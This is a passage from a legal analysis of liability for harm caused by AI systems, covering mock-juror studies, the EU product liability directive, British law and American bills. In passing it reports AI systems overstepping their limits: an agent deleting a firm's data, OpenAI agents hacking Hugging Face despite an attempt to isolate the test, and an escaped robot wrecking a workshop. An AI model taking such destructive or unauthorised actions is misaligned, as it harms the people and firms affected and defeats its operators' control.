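Jurors may also blame the AI itself, which cannot pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 199 Americans acted as mock jurors. Each read two of four stories and divided percentages of fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it, and the AI. Of the 190 who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story.

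The researchers then told the participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. For one story, three people who had all assigned 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI revised their answers differently. One moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another increased the other three shares in proportion, which left the victim with 12 per cent. The third raised the victim's share to 25 per cent and the user's to 45, which cut the company's from 40 to 30.

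In 73 per cent of the responses that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user received more blame once the AI was removed. Some of these increases came from scaling up the remaining shares, as with the second participant. In 27 per cent, the victim or the user received more than a proportional split would have given them. For the company that lost $230,000 when an agent deleted its drawings, a rise from 10 to 25 per cent of the fault would cost $34,500 in a state that reduces damages in proportion to fault. In some states, a victim near the 50 per cent threshold could lose the whole award. The participants rarely changed their percentages after learning about such thresholds, so a victim probably can't count on jurors to adjust theirs to protect the award.

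In one story, similar to the case of the deleted drawings, an AI system deleted a business's data after the victim, who managed the server, had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels. One participant assigned 65 per cent of the fault to the AI and none to the company that made it, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Participants blamed the AI in 37 per cent of the responses to this story, compared with under 10 per cent for one about an AI-written weight-loss plan. However, the researchers had also included the AI company among the causes in the data-loss story but not in the diet story, so the comparison does not show that agents attract more blame than chatbots.

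None of the stories involved a robot, so the experiment cannot show whether having a body matters. The participants also judged fault by whether each party had taken reasonable care, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. They answered alone and online, while real jurors deliberate. A real verdict form also would not list the AI.

### Experiments with cars, robots and chatbots

Studies conflict on whether people blame automated cars more than human drivers. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that blame depended on how difficult the situation was, but that people blamed automated vehicles more at every level of difficulty. Awad and other colleagues had earlier found that when a human and an automated system shared the driving and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated system less. *Low-rank human-like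 agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes another study, in which people judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it, blamed the designers more, and thought the victims deserved more compensation. If real juries react the same way, this would help claimants in robotaxi cases. But all these studies compare a machine with a human driver, so they don't show whether people would judge a car differently from a chatbot.

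*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for a decision that caused harm. Oddly, they tended to blame the robot less when its decision caused harm than when it didn't. Studies that vary the robot's body compare one kind of body with another. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* reports one experiment in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one, and another in which they put more blame on robots that seemed to act on their own.

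*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest comparison, a survey of 975 Americans about 14 AI systems. One measure combined ratings of how wrong it would be for the system to harm someone and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. On a scale from 0 to 100, a Tesla with Full Self-Driving scored highest, at about 55, and a Roomba vacuum cleaner scored lowest, at about 23. ChatGPT and a software agent called AgentGPT each scored only slightly below the Tesla. Since the Tesla and the Roomba both have bodies, a body evidently doesn't guarantee a high score. The amount of damage a system can do may matter more, but these were real products that differed in many ways, so the survey can't separate the causes.

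People who blame a machine may still blame its maker. In three studies of decisions by algorithms, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, found that people put a lot of blame on both developers and users. A simple explanation of the decision did not affect blame. Whether participants blamed the machine depended mainly on whether they thought a machine was a suitable thing to blame. A lawyer could try to find out what jurors think about this during jury selection. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blame an AI more when they see a human-like mind in it, and warns that AI could become a scapegoat. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between seeing a mind in AI and blaming it, but they had asked about the AI systems participants use in daily life rather than the ones in the stories.

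No published experiment appears to have varied only whether the system had a body. A military study comes fairly close, asking participants to judge a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone and an AI agent facing the same choice: launch a strike that might kill a child, or call it off and risk a terrorist attack. Participants blamed the human far more for calling off the strike than for launching it, but blamed the artificial agents about equally for either choice. However, some participants may have imagined the AI agent flying a drone, in which case both machines had a body.

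The methotrexate mistake would make a better experiment if the researchers compared the dispenser with the software agent, since each sends the patient a tablet for every morning without asking him. Comparing the dispenser with the chatbot would also change who decides on the dose. Even with the software agent, the researchers would have to leave out the pharmacy staff who might have caught the mistake in the agent's order.

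## Do the new European and British rules depend on a physical product?

In the European Union, the man with the methotrexate would no longer have to argue about whether a chatbot is a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability directive and lists software among the products it covers. A directive requires member states to bring their own laws into line with it, and this one, with a few exceptions, forbids them to give injured people more or less protection than it does. Britain has left the Union and still uses a statute based on the 1985 rules, so the same accident could have different legal outcomes in Paris and London.

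### Software counts however it reaches the customer

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines a product as any movable thing, including electricity, raw materials, software and digital manufacturing files. Recital 13, part of the explanatory text that helps judges interpret the articles, gives AI systems as an example of software. Software is a product whether it sits on a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription. The American argument that a company hosting a model supplies only a service therefore fails under the directive. The directive also covers a free chatbot if the company supplies it in the course of business.

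The customer in Calo's example, who cut their gums on a toothbrush printed from a faulty file, would also have a claim. Digital manufacturing files control machines such as 3D printers, and the recitals give the example of a defective design for a printed object. Open-source software falls outside the directive if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. A robot maker that builds such software into its machine is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteers who wrote it are not.

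The new rules apply to products that companies first put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The directive's original wording was "after 9 December". Because the 1985 rules cover only products launched before 9 December, a product launched on that day would have come under neither directive. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date.

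Germany's bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), is the country's first comprehensive reform of product liability since 1989. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), parliament passed it on 8 October 2026 and it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Januschewsky, an Austrian app developer, found that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. Because a directive does not by itself bind private companies, anyone suing one in Austria before the new law passes would have to rely on the Austrian statute of 1988. Judges must interpret that statute in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allows.

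Chatbots that were on the market before the changeover stay under the old rules until a substantial modification turns them into new products. An update or an AI system's continued learning can be such a modification. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a change counts as substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way. Giving a chatbot a much more capable model might meet both conditions, but adjusting its tone would not. Over the next few years, lawyers may often dispute when a particular chatbot last became a new product.

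### Responsibility after release

Hosted AI fits badly with the American focus on a product's condition at the time of sale. The European Union makes a manufacturer responsible for its software for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, which includes being able to supply updates.

The care-home robot stopped for people until its model's developer updated the model overnight. If the robot's builder had agreed to the developer's updates, the builder could not avoid liability by proving that the robot was safe when it left the factory. The developer would be liable as the maker of a defective component, and the visitor with the broken hip could claim the full amount from either company. She would not have to show that the developer had helped to design the robot, which she might have to do in the United States if the model itself were sound. The developer could avoid liability by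 proving that the fault lay in the robot's design or in the builder's instructions.

Calling the model a service would not help either company, because the directive treats a "related service" as a component. A related service is a digital service, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, that a product needs to perform one of its functions. Internet access is not a related service, but a robot that becomes dangerous when it loses its connection may be defective for that reason.

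A manufacturer in control is also liable if it fails to supply an update that the product needs to stay safe. According to the recitals, the directive creates no obligation to provide updates, so a company that leaves a fault unfixed does not breach the directive, but it must compensate anyone injured as a result. An owner who carelessly fails to install an available update may lose some or all of the compensation.

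American defence lawyers are troubled by robots that keep learning in people's homes. According to the European Union's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. The manufacturer has a defence if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, though member states can restrict this defence. The relevant knowledge for a drill is normally what was available when the maker sold it, while for a hosted chatbot it includes everything researchers discover until the developer gives up control. The chatbot developer's defence therefore gets harder to use as the science improves.

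The directive may cover products that nobody has sold. A company that develops a product for its own use can count as a "manufacturer", and the rules apply to a product's first commercial use in the Union as well as its first sale. If a company's test car killed a pedestrian on a European road, as Uber's killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, the pedestrian's family might be able to claim without proving negligence.

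### Which losses count

Only natural persons, not companies, can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm. Death and personal injury are covered, as is psychological damage if it is medically recognised, affects the victim's general state of health and could require treatment. If months of conversation with a chatbot left a teenager with a depressive illness, she would have a covered injury even without any physical contact.

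Damage to property also counts, except damage to the defective product itself or to things the owner uses only for work. Januschewsky notes that claimants no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage. The directive also covers the destruction or corruption of private data, while American courts have not settled whether such losses count. If an agent deletes someone's family photographs, the owner can claim the cost of recovering them, but has no material loss if a backup can restore them for free.

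But the directive is stricter about data than about objects. Suppose a freelance designer keeps holiday pictures and client work on one laptop. If a household robot crushes the laptop, she can claim for it because she does not use it exclusively for work. If a software agent deletes a folder that she uses for both purposes, she cannot claim for it under the directive, which excludes data with any professional use. According to the recitals, lawmakers wanted to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. Having a body still changes the result here because it affects whether a system damages objects or data.

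The company that stored architects' drawings would recover nothing under the directive, whether a robot smashed its server or a software agent wiped it. In the United States, it would have a straightforward claim for at least the smashed server.

Purely financial loss is also excluded. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a firm selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. It adds that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear such losses. Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent committed him to a sponsorship in Davos, would therefore have to claim in contract or under national rules on fault. Where the harm is covered, a company cannot use its terms to exclude or cap its liability to the injured person.

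### Proving the defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to propose a safer design. A warning does not cure a defect, so a notice under every answer that the chatbot makes mistakes would protect its developer less than it might under Geistfeld's proposal. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, and the recitals give the example of a person who loses concentration while operating a machine, as George McGee did when he reached for his phone.

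The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. In many European countries this has been difficult because claimants have had little right to see the other side's documents. Under the new rules, a claimant who presents a plausible case can get a court order for relevant evidence. The company may have to compile new documents and present them in an understandable form. The court has to keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets.

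A court must also presume a defect in three situations:

- the company does not hand over evidence that it had to disclose;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

The third will often help someone whom a robot has run into. A wrong sentence from a chatbot is seldom an obvious malfunction, but the chatbot's user may be able to rely on a further presumption that applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link with the harm, is likely. The European Union's recitals name machine learning as a source of such complexity. A claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works, or how that makes the case harder to prove. The company can rebut any of these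 presumptions.

BVMed (2026), the association of Germany's medical technology companies, fears that the changes will bring a significant increase in mass claims and more lawsuits paid for by outside investors.

The directive would also have changed what Tesla owed for the Key Largo crash. Under the directive, another person's contribution to an accident does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. Tesla would therefore have owed the two bystanders all of their compensation instead of a third, and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. The directive provides only for compensation, so Tesla would have owed no punitive damages under it. European courts also generally award much smaller sums for death and injury.

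### When the harm comes from advice

Under Recital 13, information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the content of e-books or media files. This exclusion resembles the American distinction between the flight chart and the mushroom guide. A design file for a 3D printer is a product because a machine carries it out, while an e-book of instructions is not, because a person reads it. A chatbot's advice is hard to place in either category, since software produces it and a person acts on it.

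Developers will probably cite *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper column recommended grated horseradish for aching joints and advised readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes, the same type of mistake as writing "daily" for "weekly". A subscriber kept it on for about three hours and suffered a painful skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

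The facts of the case fit a chatbot better than the court's reasoning does. The court treated the advice as a service separate from the printed paper, and so not as one of the paper's characteristics. A chatbot is much harder to separate from its answers, because the software exists to produce them. The recital's examples of information are also works finished before anyone opens them, whereas a chatbot composes its answer by running. The same recital recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution".

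The man with the methotrexate therefore has the better argument, especially if he complains of a flaw that affects every user, such as the lack of a dose limit. The developer's best reply is that a newspaper could print the same wrong dose and owe no compensation. No court has had the chance to decide between these arguments under the new directive. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) observes that judges will have to work out when a software error justifies compensation.

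His three versions of the accident compare like this:

| | Pill-dispensing robot | Chatbot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a product? | Yes, with the hosted model as a component | Yes | Yes |
| Can the maker rely on the exclusion for information? | No, because a motor acts on the schedule | Perhaps | Probably not, because the agent places the order itself |
| Is the poisoning covered? | Yes | Yes, if bad advice can be a defect | Yes |
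| Is wasted money covered if nobody is hurt? | No | No | No |
| How might the maker blame the patient? | He did not check the label | He did not check the label and counted out the tablets himself | He took what the pharmacy sent without checking the schedule |

In the agent's version, the developer could not reduce its liability by blaming the pharmacy staff who missed the error, because their failure to catch it is a third party's omission, like McGee's driving. The patient's own carelessness could still reduce or defeat his claim.

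### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. Unlike product liability, it would have let businesses claim, and would have covered any kind of damage that national law recognises.

The proposal would have made it easier to link a developer's fault to what its AI did. Suppose the company with the architects' drawings could prove that the agent's developer had carelessly skipped a legally required test. The company would still have to show that skipping the test led the agent to delete the drawings, which may be impossible with a neural network. Under the proposal, the court could have presumed that link if it was reasonably likely, although for AI outside the high-risk categories the presumption would generally have applied only where proof was excessively difficult. Courts could also have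 ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement and as part of a drive to simplify European law, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The break-in at Hugging Face revived the subject. In October 2026 Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". His Italian colleague Brando Benifei discussed the gaps it had left with Jahangir (2026) in the interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers testing and development, and argued that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

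Neither comparison is quite right. The new product liability rules already treat AI much like the charger when it injures a consumer. The AI Act regulates companies but does not give an injured person a right to compensation. It can still help a claimant indirectly, because a court may presume a defect if a company breached one of the act's mandatory safety requirements. But lawmakers have delayed a core part of the act, Stanciuc notes, so claimants have fewer requirements to rely on for now.

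National law still governs mainly harm to businesses and purely financial loss, and its rules on these vary greatly between countries. French law has a general rule that anyone whose fault causes damage must repair it, which can include financial damage. The main German provision protects life, health, property and similar rights, so a German firm that loses only money usually needs a contract or a more specific legal ground to claim. The withdrawn directive would not have changed this, because it would have made fault claims easier to prove without creating new ones.

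### Britain still starts from goods

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as "any goods or electricity", including a component of another product, and does not mention software. The best-known judicial comment on whether software counts as goods comes from *St Albans v ICL* (1996), where a faulty program led a council to overestimate its population and set a local tax too low. Sir Iain Glidewell thought that a disk containing a program was goods but that the program alone was not, though he did not need to decide the point. In 2021, in a British dispute over a sales agent's compensation, the Court of Justice treated downloaded software with a perpetual licence as goods. A chatbot subscription, however, involves neither a lasting copy nor a perpetual licence.

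A body therefore matters more under the British statute than under the new directive. The maker of the pill dispenser would be strictly liable if the dispenser was unsafe, even if the flaw was in its program. The company behind the chatbot could argue that it had supplied no goods, which would leave the man to prove negligence. A company that hosted the dispenser's model could make the same argument. The British act also lets a producer avoid liability by proving that the defect did not exist when it supplied the product, so the builder of the care-home robot would have a good defence in Britain because of the overnight update, though a poor one in Germany.

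Parliament used a physical definition again in the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, which gives ministers power to make safety rules for products. It defines a product as "a tangible item that results from a method of production". Rules about a robot can take account of the software that steers it, because the robot is tangible, but a chatbot on a website is not. The 2025 act does not govern compensation, so the meaning of "goods" in the 1987 act is still uncertain. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, took on a review of product liability in 2025 that includes digital products and AI, but any change would need legislation.

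For automated vehicles, Parliament has avoided the question of what counts as a product. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident in Great Britain while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to prove a defect or carelessness. The person in the driver's seat can claim too, unless the accident happened entirely because that person carelessly let the car start driving itself at the wrong moment. An insurer can limit what it pays a policyholder who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update.

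The insurer can recover the money from whoever would have been liable to the victim, such as the car's maker. If it seeks the money from a separate company that supplied only the driving software, it faces the same argument about whether software counts as goods, but by then the victim has been paid. The scheme would have helped the pedestrian the Cruise robotaxi dragged in San Francisco. It would not cover a crash like the one in Key Largo, because a car with Autopilot is not legally considered to be driving itself.

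Nobody injured by a chatbot has anything similar. In November 2026 MPs and peers called for safety testing of chatbots, but the 2025 act did not let ministers require it for software without a tangible product. If Parliament made testing compulsory, a British claimant could use a skipped test as evidence of negligence. In an EU country with such a requirement, a court could presume that the chatbot was defective because the test was skipped.

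## What would American legislation change?

A bill before the U.S. Senate would do much of what the European directive does by declaring every AI system a product. The other American proposals are narrower. Some cover only chatbots or only software agents that break into computers, and a few would protect developers from lawsuits or state law. Very little of this is in force. Any federal bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

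### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) on 29 September 2025. The bill defines an AI system as any software or tool that uses computational methods to make or assist with predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions. This definition covers both standalone systems and those inside hardware, and it is so broad that it might include a spreadsheet. The chatbot that answered the man with the methotrexate would therefore be a product, and so would the model behind his pill dispenser, wherever it ran. A cracked lens on a robot's sensor is not software, so a claim about the lens would probably stay under state law.

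A claimant could win by proving that the developer was careless in its design or warnings, or that the system failed to match an express promise. The fourth route is strict liability for a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", a phrase taken almost directly from section 402A.

It is unclear how much that fourth route would add. The bill normally requires a claimant who challenges a design to prove a reasonable alternative design. It places this requirement under the negligence route, but describes the claims it covers as involving an "unreasonably dangerous" product, which is the language of strict liability. Claimants will argue that they can avoid the requirement by pleading strict liability, and developers will argue that it covers both routes. If the developers are right, the man would still have to propose a safer design, as he would in Texas today, unless the existing one was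 "manifestly unreasonable".

Other parts of the bill would help him prove a defect. A jury could infer one from the accident itself, roughly as it can under the malfunction doctrine. A system that broke a safety law would automatically count as defective, while obeying the law would be evidence in the developer's favour but not a complete defence. The bill also counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, so a developer could not argue that nobody had designed the behaviour that hurt him. Because design includes training, a batch of mislabelled prescriptions would probably be a design flaw too, which leaves little room for Herbosch's suggestion that bad data is a manufacturing defect. A claimant could easily propose correct labels as the alternative design.

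The bill is poorly suited to hosted models. Its test for defective design applies "at the time of sale or distribution", and its test for warnings depends on what the developer knew when the product left the developer's control. A hosted model never leaves its developer's control, and the bill, unlike the European directive, does not clearly make developers responsible for updates.

### Money, businesses and contract terms

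For people harmed by disembodied AI, the bill's definition of harm may matter more than its definition of a product. Harm under the bill includes financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. The economic loss rule would no longer be an obstacle for Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent committed him to a sponsorship in Davos.

The company that lost its architects' drawings would probably be in a worse position. The bill's headings refer to liability for harm to a "business or consumer", and its findings mention small businesses. But the section on who can sue lists only individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General. Unless a court read "individual" very broadly, the company would have only its state claims.

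It would still gain something from the bill's rules on contracts. A developer could not use its contract to waive a customer's rights or "unreasonably" limit liability, under either the bill or state law. The bill does not define "unreasonably", but a cap of $1,200 on a loss of $230,000 would probably count. Such caps are normal in business software contracts, so this could be one of the bill's most expensive provisions.

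The same rule might let robotaxi passengers avoid arbitration, because it forbids terms that rule out "any forum or procedure", but the bill doesn't mention arbitration specifically. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause even though a federal statute barred consumers from waiving their rights, because the statute did not mention arbitration. The bill's wording is stronger, but a company in Cruise's position would still argue that it doesn't cover arbitration.

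### Developers and deployers

The bill calls anyone who uses or operates an AI system a "deployer". A deployer takes on a developer's liability by substantially modifying or deliberately misusing the system. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can owe whatever the developer would have owed. Otherwise, the court must dismiss the deployer once a solvent developer is before the court.

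Suppose the visitor whom the care-home robot knocked over sued under the bill. The model's developer would be the main defendant, and the fleet company and the care home could probably get the claims against them dismissed. The robot's builder would be a developer if it had trained its own version of the model. If it had installed a licensed model unchanged, it could call itself a deployer and ask for dismissal too, which would be an odd result for the company that sold the machine. The visitor could still sue the builder under state law, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict and lets states provide stronger protections.

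When a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion" that it caused. Joint and several liability normally lets the victim collect all the damages from either defendant, whereas liability for a portion limits each defendant to its own share. If the developer caused 80 per cent of a $100,000 injury and then went bankrupt during the lawsuit, the victim could collect either $100,000 or $20,000 from the deployer, depending on how a court read the phrase.

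### The objections and the sponsors' reply

The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the injury happened earlier. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* that this raises questions of due process and fairness. The due process objection is probably the weaker one, because courts usually uphold retroactive civil laws when Congress has been explicit. The fairness objection is stronger, because a developer cannot go back and insure a chatbot it released last year.

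The libertarian magazine Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) raises a broader objection, that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The sponsors' one-page summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, replies that innovation and safety "are not mutually exclusive". The bill does not tell developers how to build anything, and a company that hurts nobody would owe little in damages. But it would still have to pay to defend itself against claims that eventually failed, and the sponsors' reply does not address that cost.

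In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, the Transparency Coalition, which supports the bill, points out that product liability has covered everything "from car brakes to aspirin". Unlike chatbots, those products do not produce language. The bill's findings state that it sets rules "without implicating expressive speech", but a finding by Congress cannot remove a First Amendment defence, and the bill does not mention section 230. A chatbot company could therefore lose on the product question and still argue that the claim punished speech.

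The bill has not moved far. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, an unofficial tracker, lists it as still in the Senate Judiciary Committee.

### Agents that hack

The attack on Hugging Face led to a different kind of proposal, a bill that does not depend on whether AI agents are products. The bill followed a hearing that Hawley chaired on 30 September 2026. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties pressed at the hearing for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes Hawley as saying of agents that "at the end of the day, they're a product".

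Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act around 1 October. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute. A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes separate standards for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and had failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both could face civil and criminal liability, and federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

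The bill responds to the current statute's requirement of intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the hearing that the reports on the attack would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee", but no employee ordered the attack. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not look to the statute as it stands. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju disagreed, arguing that only the first company whose agents carried out such an attack could say it hadn't known they might.

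Kajunju's argument gets stronger with every incident, but knowing that something might happen still falls short of intending it. The new bill would largely remove that obstacle to prosecuting developers, because "should have known" is a negligence standard. That standard is also the bill's most questionable feature as a criminal statute. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, and American criminal law seldom imprisons people for carelessness alone.

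The civil part would favor Hugging Face. OpenAI built and ran the agents and knew they could hack. The parties would dispute whether its attempt to isolate the test was a reasonable safeguard. Hugging Face would not have to show a sale or a product, and its clean-up costs would count as a loss. The sponsors would have to address the statute's ban on claims for negligent software design. Applying the criminal part to the July attack would be unconstitutional, because Congress cannot make past conduct a crime.

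Bailey's other objection is that hacking laws are supposed to be neutral about technology, and this bill would single out AI agents. It would also do nothing for the owner of the workshop that an escaped robot wrecked, though she hardly needs it because ordinary negligence law already covers her machine.

Most of the Republicans at the hearing worried about China instead. Rick Scott of Florida said the country had to stay competitive in AI, and Joni Ernst of Iowa said it must not fall behind. OpenAI said it was working with Congress on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but did not endorse Hawley's. The day before, at the White House, AI executives had signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". Hugging Face could not sue over a broken moral commitment, but a state might use one as evidence that a company had deceived the public.

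Ohm wanted Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for developers. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since released a draft called the CLAIM Act (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It would make it easier for third parties, who can't rely on a contract with the developer, to sue AI developers. This could matter a good deal to someone like Suzanne Adams, whose son had the conversations that allegedly led to her death.

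Two House bills would help claimants only indirectly. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct a federal standards agency to publish guidance on securing agents. A victim could use that guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Representative Lieu's office, describes a bill that would make companies preserve model weights and other records after certain incidents. A claimant's expert needs those records, and a developer might otherwise discard them.

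### Chatbots in New Jersey

The strictest proposal, New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, covers only chatbots. Introduced on 5 October 2026, it would classify them as consumer products and give each provider a duty to ensure that using its chatbot "does not cause injury to a user" (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). A provider could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care, and even if somebody else had supplied the chatbot. The bill covers general-purpose, customer-service and companion chatbots, and also applies to businesses that distribute them.

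Its sponsors based it on the People-First Chatbot model bill, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay wrote for state legislatures. The model bill treats chatbots "as products, not people".

Read literally, the duty goes beyond strict liability, because the claimant would not have to prove a defect. The man with the methotrexate would then only have to show that he followed the chatbot's answer and was poisoned. The duty can also be read more mildly. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* reproduces a summary stating that the bill would "expressly subject chatbots to product liability claims", which normally require a defect. The milder reading is easier to defend, because no developer could prevent every wrong answer.

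June Rodgers's claim over the risk-scoring formula failed under New Jersey law. The bill would settle whether something is a product, the question she lost on, but only for chatbots, so it wouldn't cover a formula that scores defendants.

Users could sue for their losses and legal fees, and violations of the bill's specific requirements would carry civil penalties of $5,000 each. Providers owe the duty to users, so a person whom a user attacks might have no claim under it. The bill could also make some claims harder to prove because, to protect privacy, it generally stops providers from keeping chat logs for more than two years. An adult in New Jersey usually has two years to sue over an injury, but for a child that period starts at 18. If a 14-year-old is hurt and nobody sues until he is 19, the provider may have properly deleted the best evidence.

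A committee approved the bill on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention, and sent it to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, where it remains. New Jersey's legislative session runs until January 2028, so the bill has more time than its federal counterparts. A rival bill, A5090, would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain harmful conduct. Unlike the first bill, it would excuse companies that had made reasonable efforts.

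Ross Barnes, who runs an AI consultancy in Britain, told Giella that classifying chatbots as products was the right instinct. He said companies would build to the strictest state's standard rather than maintain fifty versions, and he warned against rules that lock in today's technology.

The GUARD Act, a chatbot bill in Congress, relies on criminal penalties. It would ban AI companions for minors and punish companies whose chatbots solicit children to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by the senator's office.

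### Two state laws already in force or enacted

California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, rules out the defence that an AI acted on its own. The statute defines AI by its ability to influence "physical or virtual environments", so it applies equally to robots and chatbots.

The statute has a limited effect. It creates no new claim and does not classify AI as a product. A defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. If California sued over an agent that had deleted public records, the developer could not argue that "the agent did it", but it could argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the problem. These two arguments will often be nearly the same. The statute is most useful when jurors are inclined to blame the AI and excuse its maker entirely, as the mock juror did in the case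 of a deletion.

Colorado passed a law in 2026 that divides fault between developers and deployers. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the rule applies to claims under the state's antidiscrimination law over important decisions that automated technology materially influenced. If a landlord's screening software unlawfully rejected a tenant, and a court found the developer 70 per cent at fault and the landlord 30 per cent, their shares of a $10,000 loss would be $7,000 and $3,000. The rule is clearer than the AI LEAD Act's, but it would not apply to a claim for a physical injury such as a broken hip.

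### Shields for developers

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed protecting AI developers from some civil lawsuits if they publicly disclosed their models' design specifications, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025). The protection would apply when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used the AI to serve a client.

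The man who asked a chatbot about his own tablets would keep his claim because no professional stood between him and the chatbot. If his pharmacist had used the model to read the prescription, he would normally have to sue the pharmacist instead. This resembles the learned intermediary doctrine for drugs and medical devices, under which a doctor receives a warning and can act on it. The bill's main weakness is that a published specification would not tell a pharmacist which prescription the model was about to misread.

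### Overriding state law

The number of state AI laws has prompted several proposals to replace them with federal ones. In 2025, 38 states enacted about 100 AI measures, according to *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, by the law firm Leake & Andersson.

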